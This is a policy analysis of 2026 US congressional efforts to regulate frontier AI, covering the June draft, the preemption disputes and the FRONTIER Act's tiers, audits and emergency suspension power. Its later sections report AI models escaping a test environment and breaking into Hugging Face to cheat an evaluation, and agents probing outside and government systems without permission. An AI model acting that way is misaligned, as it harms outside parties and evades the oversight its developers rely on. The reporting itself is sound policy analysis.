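Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had launched the commission in December 2025, two days before Trump's order against state AI laws. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) names its three co-chairs as Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the June draft on the day it appeared. In their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they thanked Obernolte and Trahan for the bipartisan effort but wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They added that many of the organisations they had consulted agreed with them that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They did not mention preemption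 or any other provision.

Lieu was more specific at a press conference on June 9. He called it "terrific" that members were working on the subject, but said the draft would not work because it left out too many issues, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). He cited intense opposition from civil rights, labor and AI safety groups, and promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year. He also faulted the drafters for publishing the text before building a consensus, Legis1 reported.

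*Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lieu had also balked at preemption before the draft's release, as had Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. Liccardo's reluctance was the worse sign for the draft because he was a moderate who wanted a bipartisan deal. If this version of preemption put him off, few other Democrats were likely to accept it.

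Lieu was right that the draft left out a lot. But adding rules on privacy or algorithmic bias would have made it harder to pass in a Republican House, and Trahan had kept it narrow on purpose. The commission also had a political reason not to support the draft, because Democratic leaders were building a party agenda on AI for the midterms, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, is an ex officio co-chair of the commission. His name is not on its statement, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the draft in June. In the second week of June, his staff resumed separate talks with the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, on a package of children's online safety bills called the KIDS Act. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*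 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Pallone was willing to make a deal with Republicans on technology, but the vote is little evidence of what he thought about blocking state AI laws.

### What Republican leaders wanted

The day before the release, Speaker Mike Johnson said he was "very optimistic" about a framework that would protect people without over-regulating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). Within a week he told reporters that he had not reviewed the proposal. He said the House would take up AI legislation "as soon as we are able to build consensus around a package".

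Johnson already preferred the White House's AI framework. On March 20 he, Guthrie, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairmen of the Judiciary and Science committees promised to act on it in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). The framework asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation article. Because this test depends on how much a law burdens companies, it could allow Congress to preempt state rules on hiring software or chatbots that the June draft would leave in place.

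The evidence that Republican leaders found the draft's preemption too narrow is mostly indirect. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan saw a gap between the draft and Guthrie's "laser focus on AI preemption". According to The Markup (2025), Guthrie introduced the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and called it necessary to resolve a patchwork of state rules. The June draft would leave much of that patchwork in place.

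Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, does not seem to have taken a public position on the draft in June either. He wanted to relieve companies of federal rules, whereas Obernolte and Trahan proposed new ones. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) described his "light-touch" approach, which could preempt state rules, and his bill for a regulatory "sandbox". In his opening statement at a hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, he said the bill would help developers use AI in new ways where outdated federal regulations hindered them. In the spring of 2026 he was also working on children's safety, including a chatbot bill with two Democrats and another Republican.

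Other conservatives opposed any preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in the week after the release, the Washington Examiner reported. Wendler and colleagues noted that Republican lawmakers in conservative states had condemned the idea and were pressing ahead with their own AI rules. Republican members of Congress were already disagreeing in public about AI's effect on children and voters a week after the White House published its framework in March, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

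### The White House and mandatory duties

The White House's March framework opposed creating a new federal rule-making body for AI. It called for existing agencies to oversee AI in their own sectors and for industry-led standards. The June draft would give regulatory powers to CAISI and the Commerce Department, though it would not create an entirely new agency. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that this would have seemed out of step with the administration before Trump moved towards oversight that spring.

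That move left open the question of mandatory duties, because reviews under Trump's June 2 order were voluntary. Wendler and colleagues reported that Obernolte and Trahan had struggled to agree on whether to require federal vetting. The White House took no public position on the answer they reached.

Later in June the administration restrained AI companies without a new law. It imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, an episode Lau and colleagues describe more fully. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing them, and the administration then imposed the controls. It lifted them on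 June 30 but reserved the right to reconsider. Near the end of the month it also had OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations.

So the White House's doubts seem to reflect a reluctance to put permanent duties into law, since they can't have been about government control itself. Trahan used the episode to argue for a statute, complaining that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". The safety rules in her draft would have given officials regular audits to base such decisions on, but would not have limited the government's power over exports.

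### The rival package

Four days after the draft's release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the White House was negotiating a different preemption deal with Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had helped kill the 2025 moratorium. In exchange for blocking some state AI laws, the White House would support three of her priorities:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable steps against harm to children;
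- the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorized digital copies of themselves;
- age verification requirements.

White House officials met children's safety groups on June 8, and separately met technology companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Jon Schweppe of the conservative American Principles Project, who attended, said the officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" (*White House's new push to block state AI laws*, Politico, 2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration had no position on the proposals and was only gathering opinions.

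Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would block state legislation only on "the same subject matter" as its federal rules. Bullock wanted a similar change to the June draft, so that Congress would displace only the state laws it replaced. Schweppe, however, said the advocates at the meeting believed the White House's version would override most state rules on children and technology, and that they would support it only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced the state ones. They also asked for limits on children's use of chatbots. One conservative advocate would accept preemption on child safety but feared that the White House would use the package to block other AI laws.

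The companies at the meeting also wanted preemption, but they disagreed about what to accept in exchange for it. Meta supported a bill to make app stores verify users' ages, while Apple and Google opposed it. By mid-June, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) listed the bill as part of the package.

Trahan told Politico that Blackburn's effort sounded partisan and had no chance of passing. She had an interest in saying so, but it was unclear whether any Democrat would vote for it. By June 24 the talks had other problems too. Factions within the White House disagreed about how broad the preemption should be, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The House's KIDS Act also lacked the duty to prevent harm that Blackburn considered essential.

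### The votes each version needed

Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee could approve a preemption bill without Democratic votes. The committee had approved the budget bill containing the 2025 moratorium by 30 votes to 24, on party lines. If the same 54 members voted on the June draft and every Democrat opposed it, Guthrie could lose two Republicans and still pass it. If Trahan and Scott Peters, the two Democratic supporters on the committee, voted for it, he could lose four.

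The margin was narrower in the full House, which had passed that budget bill by a single vote. A few conservatives like Roy could therefore defeat a preemption bill if no Democrats supported it. The June draft had three Democratic supporters, enough to offset only three such defections. A bipartisan bill can win broad support when the committee's leaders agree. About 70 percent of those voting supported the KIDS Act, which Guthrie and Pallone had introduced together, but Obernolte and Trahan had no comparable backing.

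In the Senate, the Republican sponsors already needed seven votes from outside their party, and would need another for each Republican who objected. If ten Republicans refused to override state laws, the bill would need 17 outside votes. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had warned that many senators worried about "trampling" the rights of states. The draft faced a separate obstacle because it would also extend the cyber-threat information-sharing law. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had been blocking that law's renewal because of the federal cybersecurity agency's past work against online misinformation.

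Changing the scope of preemption would not have solved the problem, because almost any change that gained one group's support would probably have lost another's. The groups' statements that spring and summer suggest the following trade-offs.

| Change to the June draft | Who might join | Who might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Block state laws on the use of AI too | Republican leaders, some White House officials, many technology companies | Trahan and other Democrats, more conservatives who defend state laws |
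| Block only state rules on catastrophic risk | Safety advocates such as Bullock, perhaps some Democrats | Companies seeking relief from other state laws, supporters of broad preemption |
| Let states exceed the federal rules | Unions, consumer groups, many Democrats | Obernolte, the White House, much of the industry |
| Add strong child safety rules | Blackburn, some children's groups | Companies that oppose the new duties |

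Limiting preemption to catastrophic risk looks like the smallest concession among these changes. Obernolte could still have offered the largest developers one set of safety rules, and Trahan could have answered the charge that the draft took away state laws without replacing them. But it would have done little for Republicans who wanted to stop state AI regulation generally, and they controlled the House schedule.

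Obernolte also planned to divide the draft into several bills, because its contents belonged to different committees. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved two of his AI bills, one on the security of AI systems and one to create a shared national pool of computing power and data, which was also in the June draft. Splitting the package let popular parts advance separately, so members who wanted money for AI research would no longer have to accept preemption to get it.

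### Forecasts in June and early July

Most forecasters were pessimistic. On the day of the release, Axios predicted a difficult path through both chambers, and Broadband Breakfast wrote of "daunting odds", although it thought Obernolte's position as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee gave the draft some weight. ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor because some companies and members of Congress, including the leaders of the Democratic AI group, opposed it. The law firm suggested treating the draft as a "conversation starter". Transformer had also thought more highly of the draft than of its chances of passing.

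Axios went further on June 8, concluding that the draft "isn't the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress", mainly because the White House was negotiating with Blackburn instead. Those talks were good evidence that the administration had not adopted the draft, but weaker evidence that Blackburn's rival proposal would do better. Axios acknowledged that the August recess and the approaching election would make any AI deal hard to complete, and two weeks later it reported that the rival proposal was in trouble.

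Lack of time was the most common worry. Wendler and colleagues had called the draft the last realistic chance for federal AI rules before the midterms, and Legis1 found no hearings or votes scheduled as of June 10. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said he wanted Congress to act "the sooner the better" but saw little time for it in the calendar. Zweifel-Keegan described Thune and Schumer as "bullish" on passing a preemption bill, which is hard to reconcile with what either had said. He suspected that Schumer, like many Democrats, would rather wait until after the election.

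The most encouraging sign for Obernolte and Trahan came on July 1 from Guthrie, who could schedule a markup. He said Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year and that the recent bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). He did not come close to promising a markup.

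## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026: what was kept, what changed and how it was received

Seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages, compared with the draft's 269. It would block far fewer state laws than the June draft, but the block would have no end date. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

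### Sponsors and committees

Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists five cosponsors: Trahan, Houchin, Peters, Franklin and Subramanyam. They and Obernolte are the six members who released the June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* also identifies Obernolte as the sponsor and Franklin and Trahan as cosponsors, although its headline names only the two Republicans. Trahan negotiated the proposal with Obernolte, but she is formally a cosponsor like the other four.

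The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. The second committee could change or delay the bill, but the Speaker decides how long it has to consider it.

### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

Two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment that should have had no internet access. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI software. They did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

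According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

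Houchin called the first escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the bill's announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, the government would learn of such an incident, but the public might not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. It doesn't define the phrase, but a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment fits the ordinary meaning. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it had good reason to believe this had happened.

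That report would be confidential. Congress and the president would receive a yearly summary without company names, starting by January 2028. The bill would not require the developer to warn the company attacked by its models.

The escape gave the sponsors a timely argument, but it is unlikely to have shaped the bill much. The text is date-stamped July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement, and the sponsors had been revising the June draft for weeks.

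Other members introduced AI bills that week. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Lieu, who had rejected the June draft in his role as a co-chair of the Democratic commission, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The two House bills would complement each other, since a developer needs that ability to carry out an order to suspend a model.

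### Three tiers of developer

The June draft sorted companies by revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending on AI development, and it adds a third tier.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
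| Duties added at this tier | Report on each new model, incident reports | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risk from internal use | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even before the training is finished. To enter a higher tier, it must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, and it must then also fulfill the duties of the lower tiers.

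The bill's tests use a company's revenue and spending totals for the preceding 36 months, calculated on the first day of each month. A company could therefore pass the $50 million test with average revenue of less than $17 million a year. The totals include affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

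Three invented companies show how the tests work. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar have each trained a frontier model and have no affiliates.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $9 billion | $600 million | $30 million |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $20 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Revenue in the last calendar year | $5 billion | $350 million | $20 million |
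| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Frontier developer |
| Position under the June draft | Safety framework and IVO audits | Model and incident reports only | No safety duties |

Alder would be in the top tier under either text. The FRONTIER Act would require Birch to have a framework and a yearly audit, which the June draft didn't. But if Birch had earned $600 million in the last year alone, the FRONTIER Act would replace the June draft's IVO requirement with the lighter compliance audit.

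Cedar spends more than enough to qualify for the top tier, but its revenue is too low even for the middle one. It would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it released, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or an IVO. If it used its models only internally, it might publish nothing.

Cedar would become a large developer on the first day of the month after its 36-month revenue passed $50 million. Once the law had been in force for a year, it would have 90 days from then to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. It still wouldn't need an IVO until its revenue passed $5 billion, however much it spent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants Congress to close this gap by putting developers in the top tier if they meet either test.

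King also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The bill directs the department to consider efficiency improvements when setting the threshold, which makes the ban on lowering it hard to explain.

### Audits, frameworks and a new office

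A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system in place of CAISI's director. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them every year. The June draft made these minimums optional.

The FRONTIER Act splits the June audit into two kinds of review. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no federal license, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Very large developers would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. King compares the compliance audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's assessment to judging whether its argument is sound.

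An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of that plan. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report within 30 days. State attorneys general who had opted in could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad.

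These changes move the bill closer to the Illinois audit law, with a second, more demanding review for the largest companies. How rigorous the IVOs would be depends partly on how they compete. King expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent IVOs, and thinks the threat of losing a license would discourage biased work. Bullock had predicted instead that auditors whom companies choose and pay would compete by causing them little trouble. King's argument depends on the Under Secretary noticing lenient work before a disaster exposes it. The bill adds a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the industry, which would help detect such work.

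The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the new office, so the Under Secretary would have less help than the director of CAISI would have had under the June draft. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act's largest addition is a procedure for stopping a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary could use it against any frontier developer whose development, release or internal use of a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

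The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as the state laws do, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. The June draft had left out the single-incident condition. The bill covers the same kinds of incident as the state laws, with two differences. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and it counts any help with these weapons if that help is not publicly available, whereas the state laws require expert-level help.

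The procedure would work as follows:

1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. In the June text from Lori Trahan's office (2026), an IVO had seven days and would have gone to the federal and state attorneys general. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which matters because smaller developers have no IVO.
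2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary can issue an order immediately but must explain why in writing.
3. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days. It can stop all work on a model or limit only certain users or purposes.
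4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
5. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.
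6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The district court can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A person who willfully broke an order could face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

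If a developer waited until day 10 to request a hearing, the decision might come on day 40, leaving the Secretary only five days to issue a final order. The developer could lose the use of a model for the full 45 days before a court considered any objection except a constitutional one. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, but the Secretary would only be required to publish the final ones.

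An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the model's weights, unless they knew of the order and were working with the developer to evade it. For a model with public weights, the power would therefore be useful mainly before release.

The bill leaves unclear how bad things must be before the Secretary can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since a risk can exist now even if the harm is far off, almost any catastrophic risk could count as present. But a court would probably give more weight to the word "imminent" and expect the harm to be close.

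On that stricter reading, the government would have few options when an IVO found serious but less urgent problems. The bill still sets no fine for ignoring an IVO's recommendations. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As in June, the bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the developer would make the initial decision to release. ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the bill with providing a way to halt a release but questioned whether AI companies should make that first judgment themselves.

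The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block restrictions imposed any other way. This rule is partly a response to the Fable 5 episode, in which the administration used export controls. But it would apply only if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials who relied on a different national security concern could probably still use their other powers.

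### The new clause on state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Under the FRONTIER Act, no state or locality could adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, its test results on such risk, and related facts about a model;
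- outside audits and assessments of how a developer manages catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents.

Under the bill, the clause does not affect four kinds of state rules. States could keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate how companies and individuals use or deploy AI, provided the rules put no obligations on developers about building, testing or releasing models. They could also protect minors from harm caused by AI and govern their own agencies' purchase and use of AI.

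| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws | Blocked | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports blocked |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 | Blocked | Probably preserved, because it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| A state rule that developers test chatbots for child safety before release | Almost certainly blocked | Preserved by the exception for minors |
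| Expiry of the clause | Three years after enactment | None |

The exception for minors is stronger than the one for the use of AI because it has no condition about developers. A state could require a company to train or test a model differently to protect children, which addresses one of the main complaints about the June draft. The new clause does not mention common-law lawsuits, which the June draft expressly preserved, but ordinary product liability should still survive because it is a general rule that does not target AI developers.

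The word "new" is ambiguous. King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, and on that reading California could argue that SB 53 is safe because it was already in force. But the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to override. "New" could also mean duties beyond the federal ones, in which case states could still enforce rules that match the federal ones. The sponsors could settle the question by naming the state laws in the bill or deleting the word.

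Incident reporting is the broadest of the three areas. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they involve catastrophic risk. If a state required developers to report cases in which a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice to adults, a company could argue that the clause blocked the requirement, and the exception for minors would not apply. This wording supports Carson's warning, in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that courts might apply a clause meant for catastrophic risk to laws protecting patients and consumers.

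Neither the preemption clause nor the federal duties would expire. That gives the Under Secretary time to build expertise, which the June draft's three-year limit did not. It also removes the limit that Trahan defended in June as a way to make Congress return to the subject. If Congress did nothing, states could never strengthen their own rules in the three areas. The Under Secretary could strengthen the federal requirements for frameworks, but a future administration might choose not to.

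Carson also objected that the clause would take away states' powers immediately, while the federal system would take years to build. He is right about part of the system. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, California could no longer enforce its framework rules, but the federal framework duty would not begin until the end of 2027. The channel for federal incident reports might not open until the middle of 2027. A very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one available for hire, so probably not before the second half of 2028. But the simpler compliance audits would be due by the end of 2027, about when Illinois's own audit rule takes effect.

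Congress could fix this by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal rule takes effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked for such a change.

### What Obernolte and Trahan dropped

The bill leaves out nearly everything in the June draft beyond its safety rules, including layoff notices, education grants, employment forecasts, research programs and higher penalties for fraud. It also drops the extension of the cyber-threat information-sharing law, which removes one likely source of trouble in the Senate. Members would now vote on frontier safety alone, but unions would lose the draft's few provisions on jobs.

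The FRONTIER Act also drops CAISI's permanent legal basis and its $100 million a year. A separate bill by Foushee and Obernolte would authorize the center within NIST, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June, according to Foushee's office (2026). King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, but thinks it should develop methods for measuring AI models and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. The center lacked stable leadership at the time, as its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job.

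The loss of the whistleblower section is harder to explain. Bullock had asked for three main changes to the June draft: narrower preemption, clear authority over inadequate precautions, and stronger protection for employees who report serious dangers. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed preemption and partly met the second request with the emergency power, but they removed the whistleblower section instead of strengthening it. ARI said the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. That slightly overstates the gap, because any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident. However, the bill would give an employee who did so no federal protection against being fired. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three blocked areas.

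The sponsors fixed several smaller weaknesses. Incident reports would be due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to cover cases where a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, unless a test was designed to provoke that behavior. Large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They would also have to register and disclose their main owners, or pay $10,000 a day.

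The FRONTIER Act keeps the apparent drafting mistake in June's 24-hour rule, so a developer could still argue that it does not have to report the most urgent incidents to the Commerce Department.

### Reactions in July and August

Several prominent critics of the June draft responded more favorably to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock, who had called the draft "net-negative", described the Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and thought passing it would be hard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had joined the Massachusetts petition against Lori Trahan's talks, called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Trahan's office that leaves out the bill's opponents.

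Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, made a clearer shift. It had opposed the June draft because the preemption clause could have prevented states from adopting even light rules on AI transparency and testing. In August it endorsed the new bill as the "best proposal (so far)". In its *ICYMI*, Lori Trahan's office attributes the change to the narrower clause, which it says leaves state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement intact. That is accurate for child safety and procurement, but state authority over privacy and consumer protection is less secure because the exception for rules on the use of AI does not cover obligations on developers.

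The bill also appealed to people who wanted different things from it. Samuel Hammond, King's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, liked its "light-touch" approach to most of the industry. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, valued the outside evaluations as a quick way for the government to build capacity and learn what happens inside AI companies. He contrasted this with the executive branch's recent "scrambles". The bill's narrow scope helps reconcile these views, since the strictest duties would fall on only a few companies.

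ARI's criticism remained the most detailed. Carson, who had called the June draft a generational mistake, acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some of the public interest groups' main concerns. But he still objected to permanent preemption, and ARI did not endorse the bill.

The Alliance for Secure AI said in June that the draft's protections were too weak to justify preempting state laws. In an August 3 commentary in Fortune (2026), it argued that Congress should not let the dispute over state laws derail federal legislation. It wanted clear legal duties for developers and welcomed the new momentum in Congress.

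Industry was cautious. TechNet, which had called the June draft a "constructive starting point", welcomed the new bill as part of a continuing discussion but did not endorse it. TechNet did not mention state laws in its statement, although avoiding a patchwork of them had been one of its main concerns in June. The FRONTIER Act would do less to prevent that patchwork, since states could again regulate subjects such as training data.

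Permanent preemption in these areas would fit OpenAI's approach better than Anthropic's. Anthropic had backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, a series that preemption would end. Its head of state government relations said the company was looking for state laws that "meaningfully" raised safety standards. OpenAI preferred to align the states around a common baseline, according to Lau and colleagues.

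Among the cosponsors, Peters was more enthusiastic than he had been in June. He said he had supported the first draft so that it could lead to a better bill, and that the process had worked. Franklin stressed that the rules would spare start-ups. Subramanyam described the situation as a "four-alarm fire", but called the bill imperfect and only a first step. He wanted something that could pass the current Congress and get the president's signature.

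## August to October 2026: the bill waits in committee

The FRONTIER Act made no progress in Congress in the three months after its introduction. In September AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems, and the heads of four leading companies backed slower development. But President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress preferred to let the companies regulate themselves.

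### The committee record

By early September the House had recorded only two actions on H.R. 9925, its introduction and its referral to two committees, both on July 23. The bill was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had called Obernolte and Trahan's proposal a possible starting point, but he used the September markup for telecommunications bills.

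| Date in 2026 | Committee action | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | Science Committee approves ten AI bills | Not yet introduced |
| July 20 | Energy and Commerce schedules a markup of 29 bills | Not yet introduced |
| July 23 | None | Introduced and referred |
| September 1 | Energy and Commerce subcommittee schedules a markup of six telecom bills | Not on the list |
| September 16 | Energy and Commerce approves five telecom bills | Not among them |

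*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published by Broadband Breakfast on September 17, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Its subheading mentions a measure with transparency rules, incident reports and outside audits. That describes the FRONTIER Act, so a reader might think it was one of the 11.

The dates make this very unlikely. Ten of the bills were probably those listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The committee approved them on June 25, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. The FRONTIER Act did not exist until four weeks later. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's big July markup was also too early, as its *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) shows.

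The eleventh may have been the AI for Secure Networks Act, one of the six bills listed in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 6 Bills, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology* (2026). The full committee unanimously approved five of the six on September 16 and left out one about foreign-made robots, according to Neenan's *House Commerce Committee Clears Five Telecom Bills* (2026).

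In June, the House passed some AI rules as part of the larger KIDS Act, which incorporated Erin Houchin's bill on chatbots and minors (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The binding duties for frontier developers had not advanced.

In mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that by October 1 Senator Mark Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 election. That left little chance of a markup in October. There is no sign that the FRONTIER Act received a hearing or a markup from August to October.

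### Rogue agents and Amodei's call for a slower pace

According to Lau and colleagues, Reuters later reported that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Google and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had broken into or probed systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, the systems included American and Australian government websites.

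The disclosures strengthened the argument for the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule. Without a federal rule, the companies largely decided for themselves when to tell Washington and how much to reveal.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report of September 29, which Lau and colleagues summarize, OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, but executives put the release schedule first. Obernolte and Trahan had dropped the whistleblower section from their proposal in July, so the bill would have given no new protection to an employee who took such a warning to the government.

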